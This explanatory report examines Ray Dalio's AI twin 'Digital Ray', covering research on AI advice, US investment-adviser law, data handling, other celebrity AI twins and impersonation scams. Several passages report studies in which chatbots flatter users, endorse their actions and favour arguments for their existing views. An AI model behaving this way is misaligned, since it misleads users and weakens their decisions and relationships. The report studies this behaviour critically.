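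Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found a similar split when they randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. The model raised average performance, but the gains depended on how well people could draw out, filter and check its answers. Those who did this badly gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit. Giving people conceptual maps of the subject narrowed the differences.

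Digital Ray's testers mostly got general principles and had to work out for themselves what to do. An experienced manager can probably tell when "be radically open-minded" is good advice and when an employee just needs a quiet word. Someone in a first job may not be able to, and is also more likely to want a mentor.

AI may help people more when they practice with it than when they ask it what to do. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practiced with a system called Vantage scored 67.6% on their final business plans, compared with 60.5% for those who did not. The comparison included only 52 students, 16 of them in the control group, and the result barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance.

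### What happens when the AI is wrong?

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others.

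Participants chose to consult the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Their confidence rose even though many of the chatbot's answers were wrong. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* (2026), participants accepted wrong answers 80% of the time.

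Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", but following the chatbot often made sense. If the two effects stayed the same size, users would gain on average whenever the chatbot was right more than 37.5% of the time (25 × 0.375 ≈ 15 × 0.625). Good language models do far better than that on puzzles. Following an AI is riskier when nobody knows how often it is right, as with Digital Ray on most subjects.

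Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) explained that paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback made them much more likely to reject the chatbot's mistakes, but didn't remove the harm. Career and investment decisions rarely come with such feedback. Someone who leaves a job on Digital Ray's advice, for example, will never see how staying would have turned out.

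### Does it help to argue with the AI?

The largest relevant experiment partly supports Dalio's advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. The decisions included dividing money between a savings account and an investment fund, estimating a tax bill, and choosing how much to share with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided without help, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one that encouraged confidence in their first thought. The chats lasted up to four minutes.

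Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with or flatter its user. It gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial view than against it. Yet the chats brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.) Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the chats to drive people further apart. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

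People changed their views more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments, as Dalio would expect. They also changed them more when it stated more facts. Neither the length of the chat nor the number of questions it asked made a clear difference. The benefit seems to have come more from information than from having one's reasoning examined. If so, a user might do nearly as well by asking for the three best facts against a plan as by debating it at length. However, the researchers didn't randomly vary the number of questions, and four minutes is short for an argument by Bridgewater's standards.

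Direct tests of AI as a critic have mostly measured how people felt about it. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a language model played devil's advocate in group discussions between senior and junior members. One junior said it was a relief not to be the only one with a different opinion. But juniors felt only slightly safer speaking up, and the difference could have been due to chance. Senior members found the AI less useful over time. According to the study, too many objections can also overload a group until it stops using the tool. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which groups considered such a critic useful for deciding how much to trust another AI.

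*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) proposes a design closer to Dalio's advice, in which the AI builds on the reasons users give for their own choice. Digital Ray can work this way if users explain their reasoning first, but those who open with "What should I do?" are asking for the kind of instruction Dalio warns against.

### Flattery in personal decisions

Sycophancy seems to do more harm when people ask about their own behavior. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering one felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right, and were about 10% less willing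 to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

This result does not necessarily contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's, though it appears to, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a critical one, so they did not measure whether people would have been better off without any AI, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks also had little to do with pride, and it is easier to accept a correction about a tax bill than about a quarrel with one's brother.

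A chatbot can also mislead people without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studied this with a game in which people guess the rule behind a series of numbers. Suppose someone sees 2, 4, 6 and thinks the rule is "even numbers going up by two", when it is really "any rising numbers". If a chatbot offers 8, 10, 12, the example is valid but doesn't reveal the mistake. A random series such as 3, 7, 20 would. In the experiment, people who used a GPT model with its default behavior became slightly more confident in their guess, by 5.4 points. The same could happen to someone who asks an AI twin for principles that support a decision they have already made, since Dalio has written enough principles to support most decisions.

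Coaching involves repeated conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. People who talked to the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social life than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family.

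In a separate test, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They felt it understood them best, but they didn't find its advice the most useful. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, liked the extra-flattering chatbot a little less than the ordinary one. Perhaps people enjoy some agreement but get tired of too much. Dalio's testers may still rate an AI twin higher if it agrees with them than if it argues as he would.

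### What a famous name changes

An AI twin might be less likely to flatter users than a general chatbot because it is meant to reproduce one person's views. A faithful copy of Dalio should tell a user that putting everything into one share is foolish, even if the user is proud of the plan. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it. Digital Ray only partly conceded in its exchange with Fortune's reporter about debt, which could be a sign of either flattery or resistance to it.

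Users might also give the answers too much weight because they carry Dalio's name. Advice to buy bitcoin may sound more convincing from Ray Dalio than from an anonymous program, even if the real Dalio would not have given it. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Cheng and colleagues, who told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The label made no clear difference to the reply's influence, but flattery had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. Dalio's reputation for unemotional, rule-based decisions could well make his twin seem objective. To measure the effect of fame, researchers would have to give people identical advice with and without Dalio's name.

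The evidence is better for a third effect, that people who consult the same source become more alike. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the chats drew people's choices together. This helps if the shared information is right, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that models can also share a bias. Believability weighting at Bridgewater counted each colleague's vote as a separate judgment. If three colleagues had all asked Digital Ray before voting, the vote would partly count Dalio's opinion three times.

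At the Singapore conference in October 2026, Dalio said that investors need decisions that are "better than random and better than the competition", LiveNews.co.nz reported. An AI twin that is open to everyone can help investors do better than random, but it offers little advantage over competitors who use it too. If many of them sell on the same day in response to the same warning, they can also push down the price they get.

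One remedy is to ask several sources. The Next Web described an app called Moot, in which five AI characters debate a user's choice and vote on it. But characters that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, even if they sound different.

### AI coaches and human coaches

In early research, AI coaching appeared to work as well as human coaching. *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (2022) reported two randomized trials, one with human coaches and one with a chatbot. After ten months, both coached groups had made more progress toward their goals than people without a coach, and the effects were almost identical in size. But the researchers compared results across separate trials, so differences between the participants could have hidden a difference between the coaches.

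De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026) later compared human and chatbot coaching in a trial described by the assessment company Deeper Signals. They randomly assigned 114 senior leaders to a human coach, a chatbot or no coaching. Only human coaching was clearly effective, with medium to large effects. If the groups were equal, each had about 38 people, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit from the chatbot. Even so, its results make the earlier tie between human and chatbot coaching look doubtful.

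*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026), a larger trial, randomly assigned 517 working adults to one of three ways of setting career goals. Some talked for about 20 minutes to "Leon", a newer kind of AI coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Others answered written questions on the same topics, and the rest only typed in their goals. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the final analysis rated their own progress on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support.

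People who used Leon outperformed those who had no support by 0.33 standard deviations, so the average Leon user did better than about 63% of the people without support. But Leon users outperformed those who used the questionnaire by only 0.08 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leon did make people feel more accountable for their progress, and people who felt more accountable tended to get more done.

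It is especially important to compare Digital Ray with a written exercise, because Dalio has already published his principles. Someone who copied ten of them into a notebook and answered honestly how each applied might get most of the benefit. Digital Ray can remember earlier conversations, so it might add more if it asked a week later whether the user had gone through with the plan, but Dalio hasn't said whether it follows up this way.

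Better evidence on human and AI coaches should arrive in 2027. *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching*, a trial registered by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compares certified coaches with a generative AI tool built for leadership development and is scheduled to end that July.

### Will financial advisers lose their clients?

Dalio told the Singapore audience that advisers who cannot work effectively with AI "will be bypassed". He was warning that advisers who use AI well will take clients from those who don't, not predicting that Digital Ray will replace advisers. The message suited the conference's organizer, the Wealth Management Institute, which was promoting its AI courses and wants 21,000 enrollments in them in three years.

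Unlike Digital Ray, a financial adviser can look at a client's accounts, work out the tax on a sale, fill in the forms, and phone a frightened client during a market crash. Advisers also have legal duties and can lose their license or be sued. Foo Mee Har, the institute's chief executive, said at the same event that while AI can generate an answer, advisers "remain accountable for the advice."

Some of an adviser's work is easier to replace. A chatbot can explain why diversification matters or question a sudden urge to sell, at any hour and for very little money. The potential audience is large. Conlon and Schwardmann put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1 billion in 2026 and list financial decisions among the subjects people bring to such models, though they don't say how many users ask about money.

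In the institute's survey of about 150 family offices, mostly in Asia, only 32% named advisers as a source of guidance on strategic decisions about their wealth and legacy. The others might turn to AI or to better advisers, but the survey doesn't show that anyone has replaced an adviser with a chatbot.

### Dalio on jobs and inequality

On X in June 2026, Dalio wrote that AI would raise productivity and lower costs over time, but would also "bring jobs down a lot" and was "a huge wealth gap producer". He added that 60% of Americans read below a sixth-grade level and asked how to make such a population productive. The previous autumn, he had called for a redistribution policy because he expected AI and humanoid robots to benefit the top 1% to 10% more than everyone else (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Ray Dalio calls for wealth 'redistribution policy'*).

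In September 2026, Dalio said the AI bubble would devastate many people (Pringle, 2026, *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*). Pringle noted how unevenly Americans own the shares that have risen with AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the poorer half of households held $0.37 trillion in shares and funds, while the richest 0.1% held $16.15 trillion, about 44 times as much.

These views are in slight tension with a product that offers mentorship to everyone. Wide access to Dalio's advice could narrow the gap between people who can afford a coach and people who can't, but in the Kenyan experiment the gap between strong and weak businesses grew even though everyone in the treatment group had the same assistant. If Digital Ray works the same way, it will most help people who already make good decisions, unless Dalio's team also teaches users how to choose among its suggestions.

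### How to find out whether Digital Ray helps

Researchers could recruit people who face a real decision within the next month, such as whether to accept a job, hire someone or move savings into shares. Each person would write down which way they were leaning and how sure they felt. The researchers would then randomly assign them to use Digital Ray, a copy of it with an invented name and a neutral voice, a questionnaire based on Dalio's principles, or no help.

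The renamed copy would give the same kind of advice as Digital Ray, so any difference in their effects would come from Dalio's name and voice. Comparing Digital Ray with the questionnaire would show whether conversation adds anything to reading the principles and thinking about them. Recording which way people lean beforehand would show whether Digital Ray changes their minds or only makes them more certain.

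Judging the decisions is the hard part, because a good decision can turn out badly. After six months, the researchers could ask participants what they had done and whether they would do it again. Experienced managers and advisers could rate the participants' original reasoning without knowing which group each person was in. The researchers could also give everyone practice problems with known answers and plant a few mistakes in the chatbot's replies, such as a portfolio whose allocations add up to 110%. The share of users who noticed the mistakes would directly measure how much users defer to the chatbot.

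With about 400 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. It would need about 2,450 people in each group, or nearly 10,000 in total, to detect a difference as small as Leon's lead over the questionnaire.

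## May it give investment advice, and what happens to what users tell it?

Anyone in the United States may publish opinions about shares, but a business that sells investment advice fitted to each customer usually has to register with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or with a state. Digital Ray has produced model portfolios and can remember facts about its users, so it comes close to giving that kind of advice. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether it does. Its operator probably doesn't have to register while the service is free. Staying unregistered would be much harder to defend if a paid version used what it remembered about someone's savings.

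### Who counts as an investment adviser

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is someone who advises others about securities (investments such as shares, bonds and funds), does so as a business, and receives compensation for it. *Applicability of the Investment Advisers Act to Financial Planners, Pension Consultants*, a 1987 SEC staff statement, explains these conditions.

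Advice can be about securities without naming a specific one. Telling someone to buy shares instead of property counts, because it compares securities with something else. A reply only about gold bars would not count, but the portfolios Digital Ray gave Krasnova mixed gold with shares or bonds.

The SEC's staff consider people to be "in the business" if they present themselves as giving investment advice, if they earn a separate fee for it, or if they give specific advice more than rarely. Compensation is also defined broadly and includes a single fee that covers several services. Open Exam Prep's *Investment Adviser Definition* (2026), a study guide for a licensing exam, summarizes it as any economic benefit.

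The Act makes an exception for publishers of genuine newspapers, news magazines and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". That wording, clearly not written with chatbots in mind, was still in the U.S. Code in November 2025.

### The newsletter and the hotline

The leading case on the exception is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until the SEC revoked its registration in 1981, after he was convicted of offenses that included misappropriating a client's funds. He kept publishing newsletters with advice on which shares to buy, sell or hold, and the SEC sued to stop him. The main newsletter had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers.

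All eight justices who took part agreed that Lowe could keep publishing, but for different reasons. Five held that he was a publisher and not an adviser, because his newsletters did not tailor their recommendations to any reader's portfolio or needs. The other three thought he was an adviser, but that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not allow the government to stop him publishing altogether.

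The majority's test was whether communications with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal". The majority also considered that the newsletters were disinterested and that Lowe had not timed them to market events. The justices noted that nobody had accused him of printing false information or promoting securities in which he had an interest.

Lowe also advertised a telephone hotline. The trial judge let him keep publishing but barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and Lowe did not challenge the ban on a hotline for personal advice before the Supreme Court. A voice conversation with Digital Ray is more like that hotline than the newsletter, because the user calls when she likes, asks her own question and hears an answer that nobody else will hear.

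### Three replies to the same investor

Suppose a 62-year-old woman with $400,000 in savings asks an AI twin what to do with her money.

It might reply that she should spread her savings among shares, property and gold. Many books make the same recommendation, and the SEC's staff do not treat a general recommendation like this as specific advice. An operator whose chatbot went no further would have little to worry about.

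It might instead offer a portfolio for a scenario, such as 20% in shares and 30% in commodities if inflation goes above 7%. This is riskier because, under the staff statement, recommending percentages to a client is specific advice. A chatbot that does this regularly could put its operator in the advice business. But specific advice can still be impersonal. Lowe won his case even though he named individual shares, which is more specific than this portfolio.

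The operator would have difficulty showing "general and regular circulation", because Lowe sent the same issue to thousands of people, whereas a language model writes each reply for one person. The operator could argue that the chatbot is like a reference book, where each reader looks up a different page. I find that argument reasonable for scenario portfolios, though it does not seem to have been tested.

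Finally, it might tell her that, at 62 and three years from retirement, she should put $80,000 in shares, $240,000 in inflation-linked bonds and $80,000 in cash. This advice is fitted to a particular person's portfolio and needs, and the justices found no such advice in Lowe's newsletters. An operator that charges for it is very likely an investment adviser.

Most of what Krasnova received was of the scenario kind. In her test, Digital Ray declined to give "personalized financial advice" but later described its value as expertise "customized to individual needs and situations". A judge would probably care more about the portfolios than about either phrase. Still, presenting oneself as an adviser is one way of being in the business of giving investment advice, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's description of itself would count as a statement by its operator.

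### How memory blurs the line

A chatbot with a memory can turn an impersonal question into personal advice. For example, a user might mention her age and retirement plans in March while discussing her career, then ask a general question in June about what to hold if inflation goes above 7%. The model might suggest 20% in shares if it had no record of the March conversation, but 10% "because you're retiring soon" if it did.

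The operator could switch the memory off for questions about investments, but a user could still type her age and savings into the question. The software would then have to ignore those details or decline to answer, and either would annoy people who came for a mentor.

If Digital Ray recommended fewer shares because the woman's PrinciplesYou personality test showed her as anxious, the advice would arguably be personal even without any information about her finances. The Supreme Court described advisers as people whose advice is "attuned to a client's concerns", and a fear of losing money is such a concern.

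Digital Ray also differs from Lowe's newsletters in timing. The justices said the exception did not cover bulletins sent in response to passing events in the market. People are most likely to consult a chatbot about their savings when prices have just dropped. But they choose when to ask, so the operator isn't using the news to push them into a trade.

Dalio is also an active investor who owns some of the assets his AI twin recommends, whereas there was no evidence that Lowe traded in the securities he discussed. Owning gold while praising it doesn't make someone a dishonest promoter, and most people would prefer an investor to follow his own advice. But if Digital Ray recommended a small company in which Dalio had a large stake, it would be hard to call the advice disinterested.

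### Does it matter whether the service charges?

The operator isn't an adviser under the Investment Advisers Act unless it receives compensation. But charging users wouldn't necessarily make it one. In Lowe v. SEC, the Supreme Court held that Lowe's newsletters fell under the Act's exclusion for publishers, even though readers paid for their subscriptions.

| | Scenario portfolios for anyone | Advice fitted to the user |
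|---|---|---|
| **Free** | Probably not an adviser | Probably not, unless the operator benefits in another way |
| **Paid** | Possibly a publisher, like Lowe | Very likely an adviser |

If Dalio later included his "public resource" in a paid membership with courses and videos, part of the fee would count as compensation for the advice. Even if it stayed free, its use might increase book sales or produce conversations that improve the software. A regulator could try to treat these as economic benefits, but book sales seem a weak basis, since the same reasoning would require an author who gave a free talk about saving to register.

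### What regulators have done about AI advice

In July 2023, the SEC proposed rules for brokers and advisers that use AI and similar technology in dealing with investors. The SEC wanted to prevent firms from influencing investors' behavior in ways that helped the firm and hurt the investor, according to *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) by the law firm Vedder Price. A trading app that earns money on every trade, for example, could learn which messages make a particular user trade more.

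The SEC dropped the plan on 12 June 2025, along with 13 other proposals. It said in its withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), that it did not intend to issue final rules and that any future action would start with a new proposal.

The withdrawal of the rules had a limited effect on Digital Ray. The rules would have applied to firms that were already brokers or advisers, so they would not have determined whether Digital Ray's operator is one. The withdrawal also did not exempt AI from the 1940 Act. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has authority over its members, and there is no sign that the operator is a member.

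Some companies accept the label that Digital Ray declined in Krasnova's test, which makes the arrangement much clearer for users. Under Range's *AI Financial Advisor Disclosure and Consent*, users agree that the company's AI adviser, Rai, gives personalized investment advice, that no human adviser reviews the advice beforehand, and that they may lose money by relying on it.

### Who runs Digital Ray?

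Dalio does not seem to have named the company that operates Digital Ray. Principles' *Fraud Warning*, a notice on his main website, mentions Principles LLC, PriOS LLC and the Dalio Family Office, any of which could be the operator.

PriOS LLC, which shares its name with Bridgewater's old management software project, is probably the best guess for the company that handles what users tell Digital Ray. People signed up for the voice beta on principles.com, according to the statement in Markets Media, and Principles' *Cookie Notice* (2024) lists the company, in Westport, Connecticut, as the contact for that site. But the notice is older than Digital Ray, and the guest page that opened in April 2026 was on a different website.

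Attempts to open that website failed, and a search found no copy of Digital Ray's terms or privacy policy. Visitors who can reach the site may well find both there. Without these documents, it is unclear what the operator disclaims, how long it keeps conversations, whether it trains the system on them, or how users can delete them.

In his October 2025 statement, Dalio described the memory and voice transcripts as optional, but he didn't say whether the software saves typed conversations automatically or what happens to the audio if someone declines a transcript. The link that Dalio (2026) posted in April ended in tags that let the website see that a visitor came from X. Such tags are common in marketing and identify the post rather than the visitor.

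### The terms of a different Dalio product

PrinciplesUs is a separate subscription product whose customers can invite their employees to use it. PRIOS runs it, and its terms do not apply to Digital Ray. They do give an idea of what one of Dalio's companies has considered acceptable for AI. Under PRIOS's *PrinciplesUs Service Terms* (2026):

- Outside companies may supply the language models.
- PRIOS may train AI on users' prompts and the replies after removing identifying details. It needs prior consent to use them in identifiable form.
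- Users keep their rights in what they enter, but give PRIOS a permanent license to use it.
- AI output is not financial, psychological or career advice, and users may not use it in place of professional advice.
- Users may not enter sensitive data, such as information about health.

If Digital Ray had the same terms, several would fit badly with "AI-powered mentorship". Career advice is one of the main things it offers, and people who describe a hard decision often mention an illness. Removing users' names may not protect them. For example, someone who writes that she owns the only bakery in a town of 900 and wants to sell it before her divorce is easy to identify.

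### Can a user delete a conversation?

Deleting a conversation with an AI twin may not delete all the information from it. Suppose a user tells the twin that she plans to leave her job, then deletes the transcript. The memory feature may have saved a separate note about her plan. If another company runs the language model, it may have its own copy of the conversation. If developers have already used the conversation in fine-tuning, they can delete it from the training data, but they can't easily remove its effect on the model.

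The operator of an AI twin can't always promise on its own that a conversation has been deleted. OpenAI, for example, normally removes deleted ChatGPT chats within 30 days, but a 2025 court order in a copyright case required it to keep conversations (Psychiatric Times, 2025). That article concerns chatbots that people use directly, and businesses that buy access to a model may get different terms.

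Until the operator's policy is clear, it would be sensible to leave out account numbers, other people's names and anything an employer shouldn't see. Most questions about a career or portfolio can be answered just as well without them.

### Who would be liable for harmful advice?

Suppose the 62-year-old follows a portfolio from Digital Ray and loses $60,000. The operator is the obvious party to sue, since it chose the instructions, the documents and the blocked topics. If it is an investment adviser, it has a fiduciary duty to her, so it must put her interests first. If it isn't, she would probably have to prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her loss. That is difficult when the service is free and the chatbot has told her it doesn't give personalized advice.

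A disclaimer would protect Digital Ray's operator less against regulators than against users. Under the PrinciplesUs terms, for example, users alone are responsible for decisions they base on AI output, and they agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Similar terms could defeat many ordinary claims against the operator. But the SEC's staff look at all the relevant facts to decide who is an adviser, so a company that gives personal advice for a fee can't escape the Act by calling it something else.

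She would have a weaker case against the supplier of the language model, because the supplier made a general tool and didn't decide to present the answers as Dalio's. The supplier and the operator may have agreed by contract which of them pays if something goes wrong, but outsiders wouldn't know the terms.

Owning a company doesn't normally make someone personally responsible for its debts, but Dalio could be responsible for his own statements. His assurance that Digital Ray "doesn't hallucinate" could therefore matter more than anything the chatbot wrote. If an invented figure caused the loss, she could cite that assurance as a factual promise made by a person. She would still have to show that she knew of it and relied on it, and his lawyers might call it loose sales talk.

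The hardest legal question may be whether a chatbot's reply is a publication or a product. If a court treated it as a publication, the operator could claim much of the protection that Lowe had. If the court treated Digital Ray as a product, a user could argue that the design was defective because nothing checked whether a portfolio added up to 100%. A court might also protect a reply that repeats a principle from Dalio's books but not a portfolio that the model made up.

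## Who else has been copied by AI, with and without consent?

Since 2024, companies have built AI twins of speakers, spiritual teachers, executives and investors, usually with the person's help and often for a monthly fee. Some of these companies have disclosed more about their software than Dalio has about his. Scammers have also impersonated Dalio, and at least one group used an old photograph and a WhatsApp account.

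### Twins made with the person's help

Reid Hoffman, the technology investor and LinkedIn co-founder, introduced Reid AI in April 2024 with a video of himself talking to it. In *Reid Hoffman meets his AI twin*, Hoffman (2024) said he wanted to see how it might challenge him, which is close to Dalio's idea of a "thought partner". He said Hour One supplied the video, Eleven Labs the voice, and a custom chatbot the answers. Popular Science's *Watch a tech billionaire talk to his AI-generated clone* reported that the chatbot used GPT-4 and drew on two decades of Hoffman's books, articles, speeches and interviews.

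The video was heavily edited, so it gave little idea of how Reid AI would handle a stranger's question. According to TechRound, Hoffman has given more than 75 speeches since 2024, not all of them in person, and also uses Reid AI for coaching and question sessions inside his organization.

Tony Robbins, the motivational speaker, sells his AI twin directly to the public. Matthew AI is a twin of the relationship coach Matthew Hussey, made on a platform called Delphi. The prices in the table come from Robbins's sales page and from FutureParty, which compared several such products.

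| AI twin | Main purpose | Price | Access | What is known about its making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Ray | Mentorship based on Dalio's principles | None published | Public link to a beta | Source material described, model not named |
| Reid AI | Speeches, staff coaching, challenging Hoffman | None known | Closed to general conversation in October 2025 | GPT-4, with named voice and video suppliers |
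| Tony Robbins AI | Coaching and motivation | $1 for 14 days, then $99 a month | Subscribers, by app or web | Talks, books and interviews, on Steno.ai's software |
| Matthew AI | Relationship advice | $39 a month | Subscribers, by voice or text | Several language models, on Delphi's software |

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a twin too, called RAI, which dates from 2026.

Prices vary far more than the technology seems to. A year of Robbins's AI costs $1,188, a year of the author Gabby Bernstein's twin costs $199, and followers of the spiritual teacher David Ghiyam can pay as little as $12. All of these products generate text with language models, so the prices probably depend more on what each person's followers will pay than on what the answers cost to produce.

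Some of these people, unlike Dalio, have published usage figures. When FutureParty compared the products, Ghiyam's twin had exchanged 1.19 million messages with 39,000 users, or about 30 each. Newser's *AI Puts Tony Robbins at Your Beck and Call* reports that Hussey counted more than a million conversations. These figures show that people use the twins, but not whether the advice was any good.

Delphi lets people control how far their AI twins may go beyond their sources. In Fox Business' *Maria Bartiromo interviews lifelike artificial intelligence clone* (2024), Delphi's chief executive, Dara Ladjevardian, described a "strictness score" that, at its highest setting, limits the twin to repeating what its sources contain. But people who ask for advice usually want someone's reasoning applied to their own situation, so Ladjevardian eventually wants a twin that can "verifiably" predict what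 the person it copies would say about something new.

Dalio's team must have chosen some balance between repeating his words and applying them. Publishing that balance would help users judge how much of an answer comes from him.

### Was Dalio the first?

Public figures outside finance launched AI twins about a year before Dalio. By September 2024, the wellness author Deepak Chopra had one that offered advice on everything "from sex to spirituality" (Mikhail, 2024, *Wellness leader Deepak Chopra launched an AI digital twin*), and Hussey launched his around the same time. So Fortune was right to call Dalio "the first of his peers to launch an accessible advice platform" in October 2025 only if "peers" means people in finance.

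The claim is harder to dismiss among investors. Hoffman had a twin earlier, but the public couldn't talk to it. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (June 2025) reported that Keith Rabois, a managing director at the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, had made one too. Axios said some executives kept their replicas for internal use and others made them public, but it didn't specify which Rabois had done. Dalio's first testers began at about the same time.

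Fortune's statement is probably true in the narrow sense that no other famous hedge fund manager seems to have opened a twin to the public before Dalio. But his still had a waiting list, so "accessible" overstated its availability.

### Are such copies an opportunity or a harm?

Business Insider asked Ladjevardian and Will Kreth this question in a 2026 debate. Kreth founded HAND (Human & Digital), which registers the identities of performers and athletes. Both men had already explained much of their thinking elsewhere.

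Ladjevardian mainly argues that a twin lets one person teach or mentor thousands. He told Fox Business that AI produces text around the clock, and that people who want their own words heard need a way to keep up. He also said that people will always prefer to learn from real humans, because humans speak from experience, and that he doesn't believe in an AI therapist that can help with everything. In *Delphi's Dara Ladjevardian*, an interview published by Delphi investor Sequoia Capital, he presents twins as a way to make people more available without replacing human contact.

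His point about experience is a good reason to prefer a twin of Dalio to a generic chatbot, at least when the twin repeats a lesson Dalio learned from a loss, as he did after the failed forecast of the early 1980s. It is a weaker reason when the twin works out something new, such as the 110% portfolio, which didn't come from anyone's experience.

Kreth is concerned with proving identity. He told Worth that both real people and virtual ones need "standards-based, resolvable persistent IDs". In his company's registry, a legal person has one identifier and each licensed virtual version of that person has its own. An app that receives a video of Dalio could then look up the video's identifier to check whether Dalio had authorized it, since a fake would have no valid entry.

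These positions are compatible, since Delphi could register every twin it makes. Each man also recommends something his own company sells. A registry would help platforms screen advertisements automatically, but it would do much less for people who never think to check, including most fraud victims.

Om.co's *The Copy and the Guru* (2026) raises an objection to Reid AI and similar twins that consent and identifiers don't address. It argues that people who send out a twin replace the chance of being surprised by someone else with "the certainty of your own archive", and that the copy becomes the relationship. This is a serious criticism of a chief executive who sends a twin to meet new employees, because those employees would otherwise have met the boss. It applies less to Digital Ray, because most of its users could not have expected to talk to Dalio. He may lose more than they do if he reads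 summaries of what people ask his twin and stops arguing with them himself.

### A fake Dalio on WhatsApp

Principles warns on Dalio's main website that people misuse his name, likeness and voice to promote false investments, recruit for jobs that don't exist and collect confidential information. According to the notice, Dalio communicates only through his official Twitter, LinkedIn and Facebook accounts, never contacts the public by private message on WhatsApp, Telegram or WeChat, and doesn't solicit investments from the public anywhere.

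In *I checked out this fake Ray Dalio Instagram investing scam*, Raines followed one of these frauds, apparently in May 2024. It began with an Instagram advertisement that used a photograph from a question session Dalio held on Reddit. The caption, written as if by Dalio, claimed he had predicted a rise in Nvidia's shares and invited readers to a free discussion group.

Raines clicked through a badly made survey and reached a WhatsApp account in the name of "Emme Osborne", supposedly a senior account manager at an investment firm in which Dalio was a partner. She added him to a 54-member group and sent a tip to buy shares in Palantir, a real software company. After a 65-day free trial, he would have to sign a contract. She promised paying customers returns of at least 80% a month and compensation for any losses. At that rate, $1,000 would grow to about $1.16 million in a year.

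The group attributed the tips to Mike Boroughs, a real financial planner whose identity it had also used. He had warned about it on LinkedIn a month earlier. From Boroughs's description, Raines concluded that the group was probably running a "pump and dump," in which the organizers buy a little-traded share, persuade members to buy it too, and sell their own holdings when the price jumps. The free tips about well-known companies cost the organizers nothing, and if any of those shares rise, members are more likely to trust the tip about the little-traded one. Raines didn't invest, so he never saw the last stage.

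The organizers of this fraud did not need AI. They used Dalio's face in the advertisement and then moved the conversation to an unknown person, presumably because they could not imitate Dalio for weeks. With a language model and a cloned voice, they could impersonate him throughout and run hundreds of such chats at once. FINRA reports that scammers have already used deepfake videos (realistic AI-made imitations) of well-known investment professionals to support frauds of this type.

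### Does an official twin help the impostors?

Before Digital Ray, Dalio's followers could assume that if Ray Dalio started a personal conversation with them, it was a fraud. That rule is now harder to apply, because an authorized AI version of Dalio holds personal conversations about careers and money, possibly in his own voice. A victim who has read about Digital Ray might find it natural for "Ray's AI" to contact them on WhatsApp.

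Dalio's own communications have not made it easy to tell the real twin from a fake. In March 2026 his fraud warning still listed three social networks as his only channels and omitted Digital Ray, so a careful reader could have taken the real twin for a fake. Invitations to the beta had gone out by email. When Dalio promoted the twin on 30 April, he used a shortened link, which fraud-awareness courses teach people to distrust because it hides its destination until clicked.

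Users might also make misleading material with the real product. Someone could coax Digital Ray into recommending 10% in bitcoin, record the reply and use the clip to advertise a bitcoin fund. The clip would be a genuine recording of Dalio's official twin, even though the advice doesn't match what he does with his own money.

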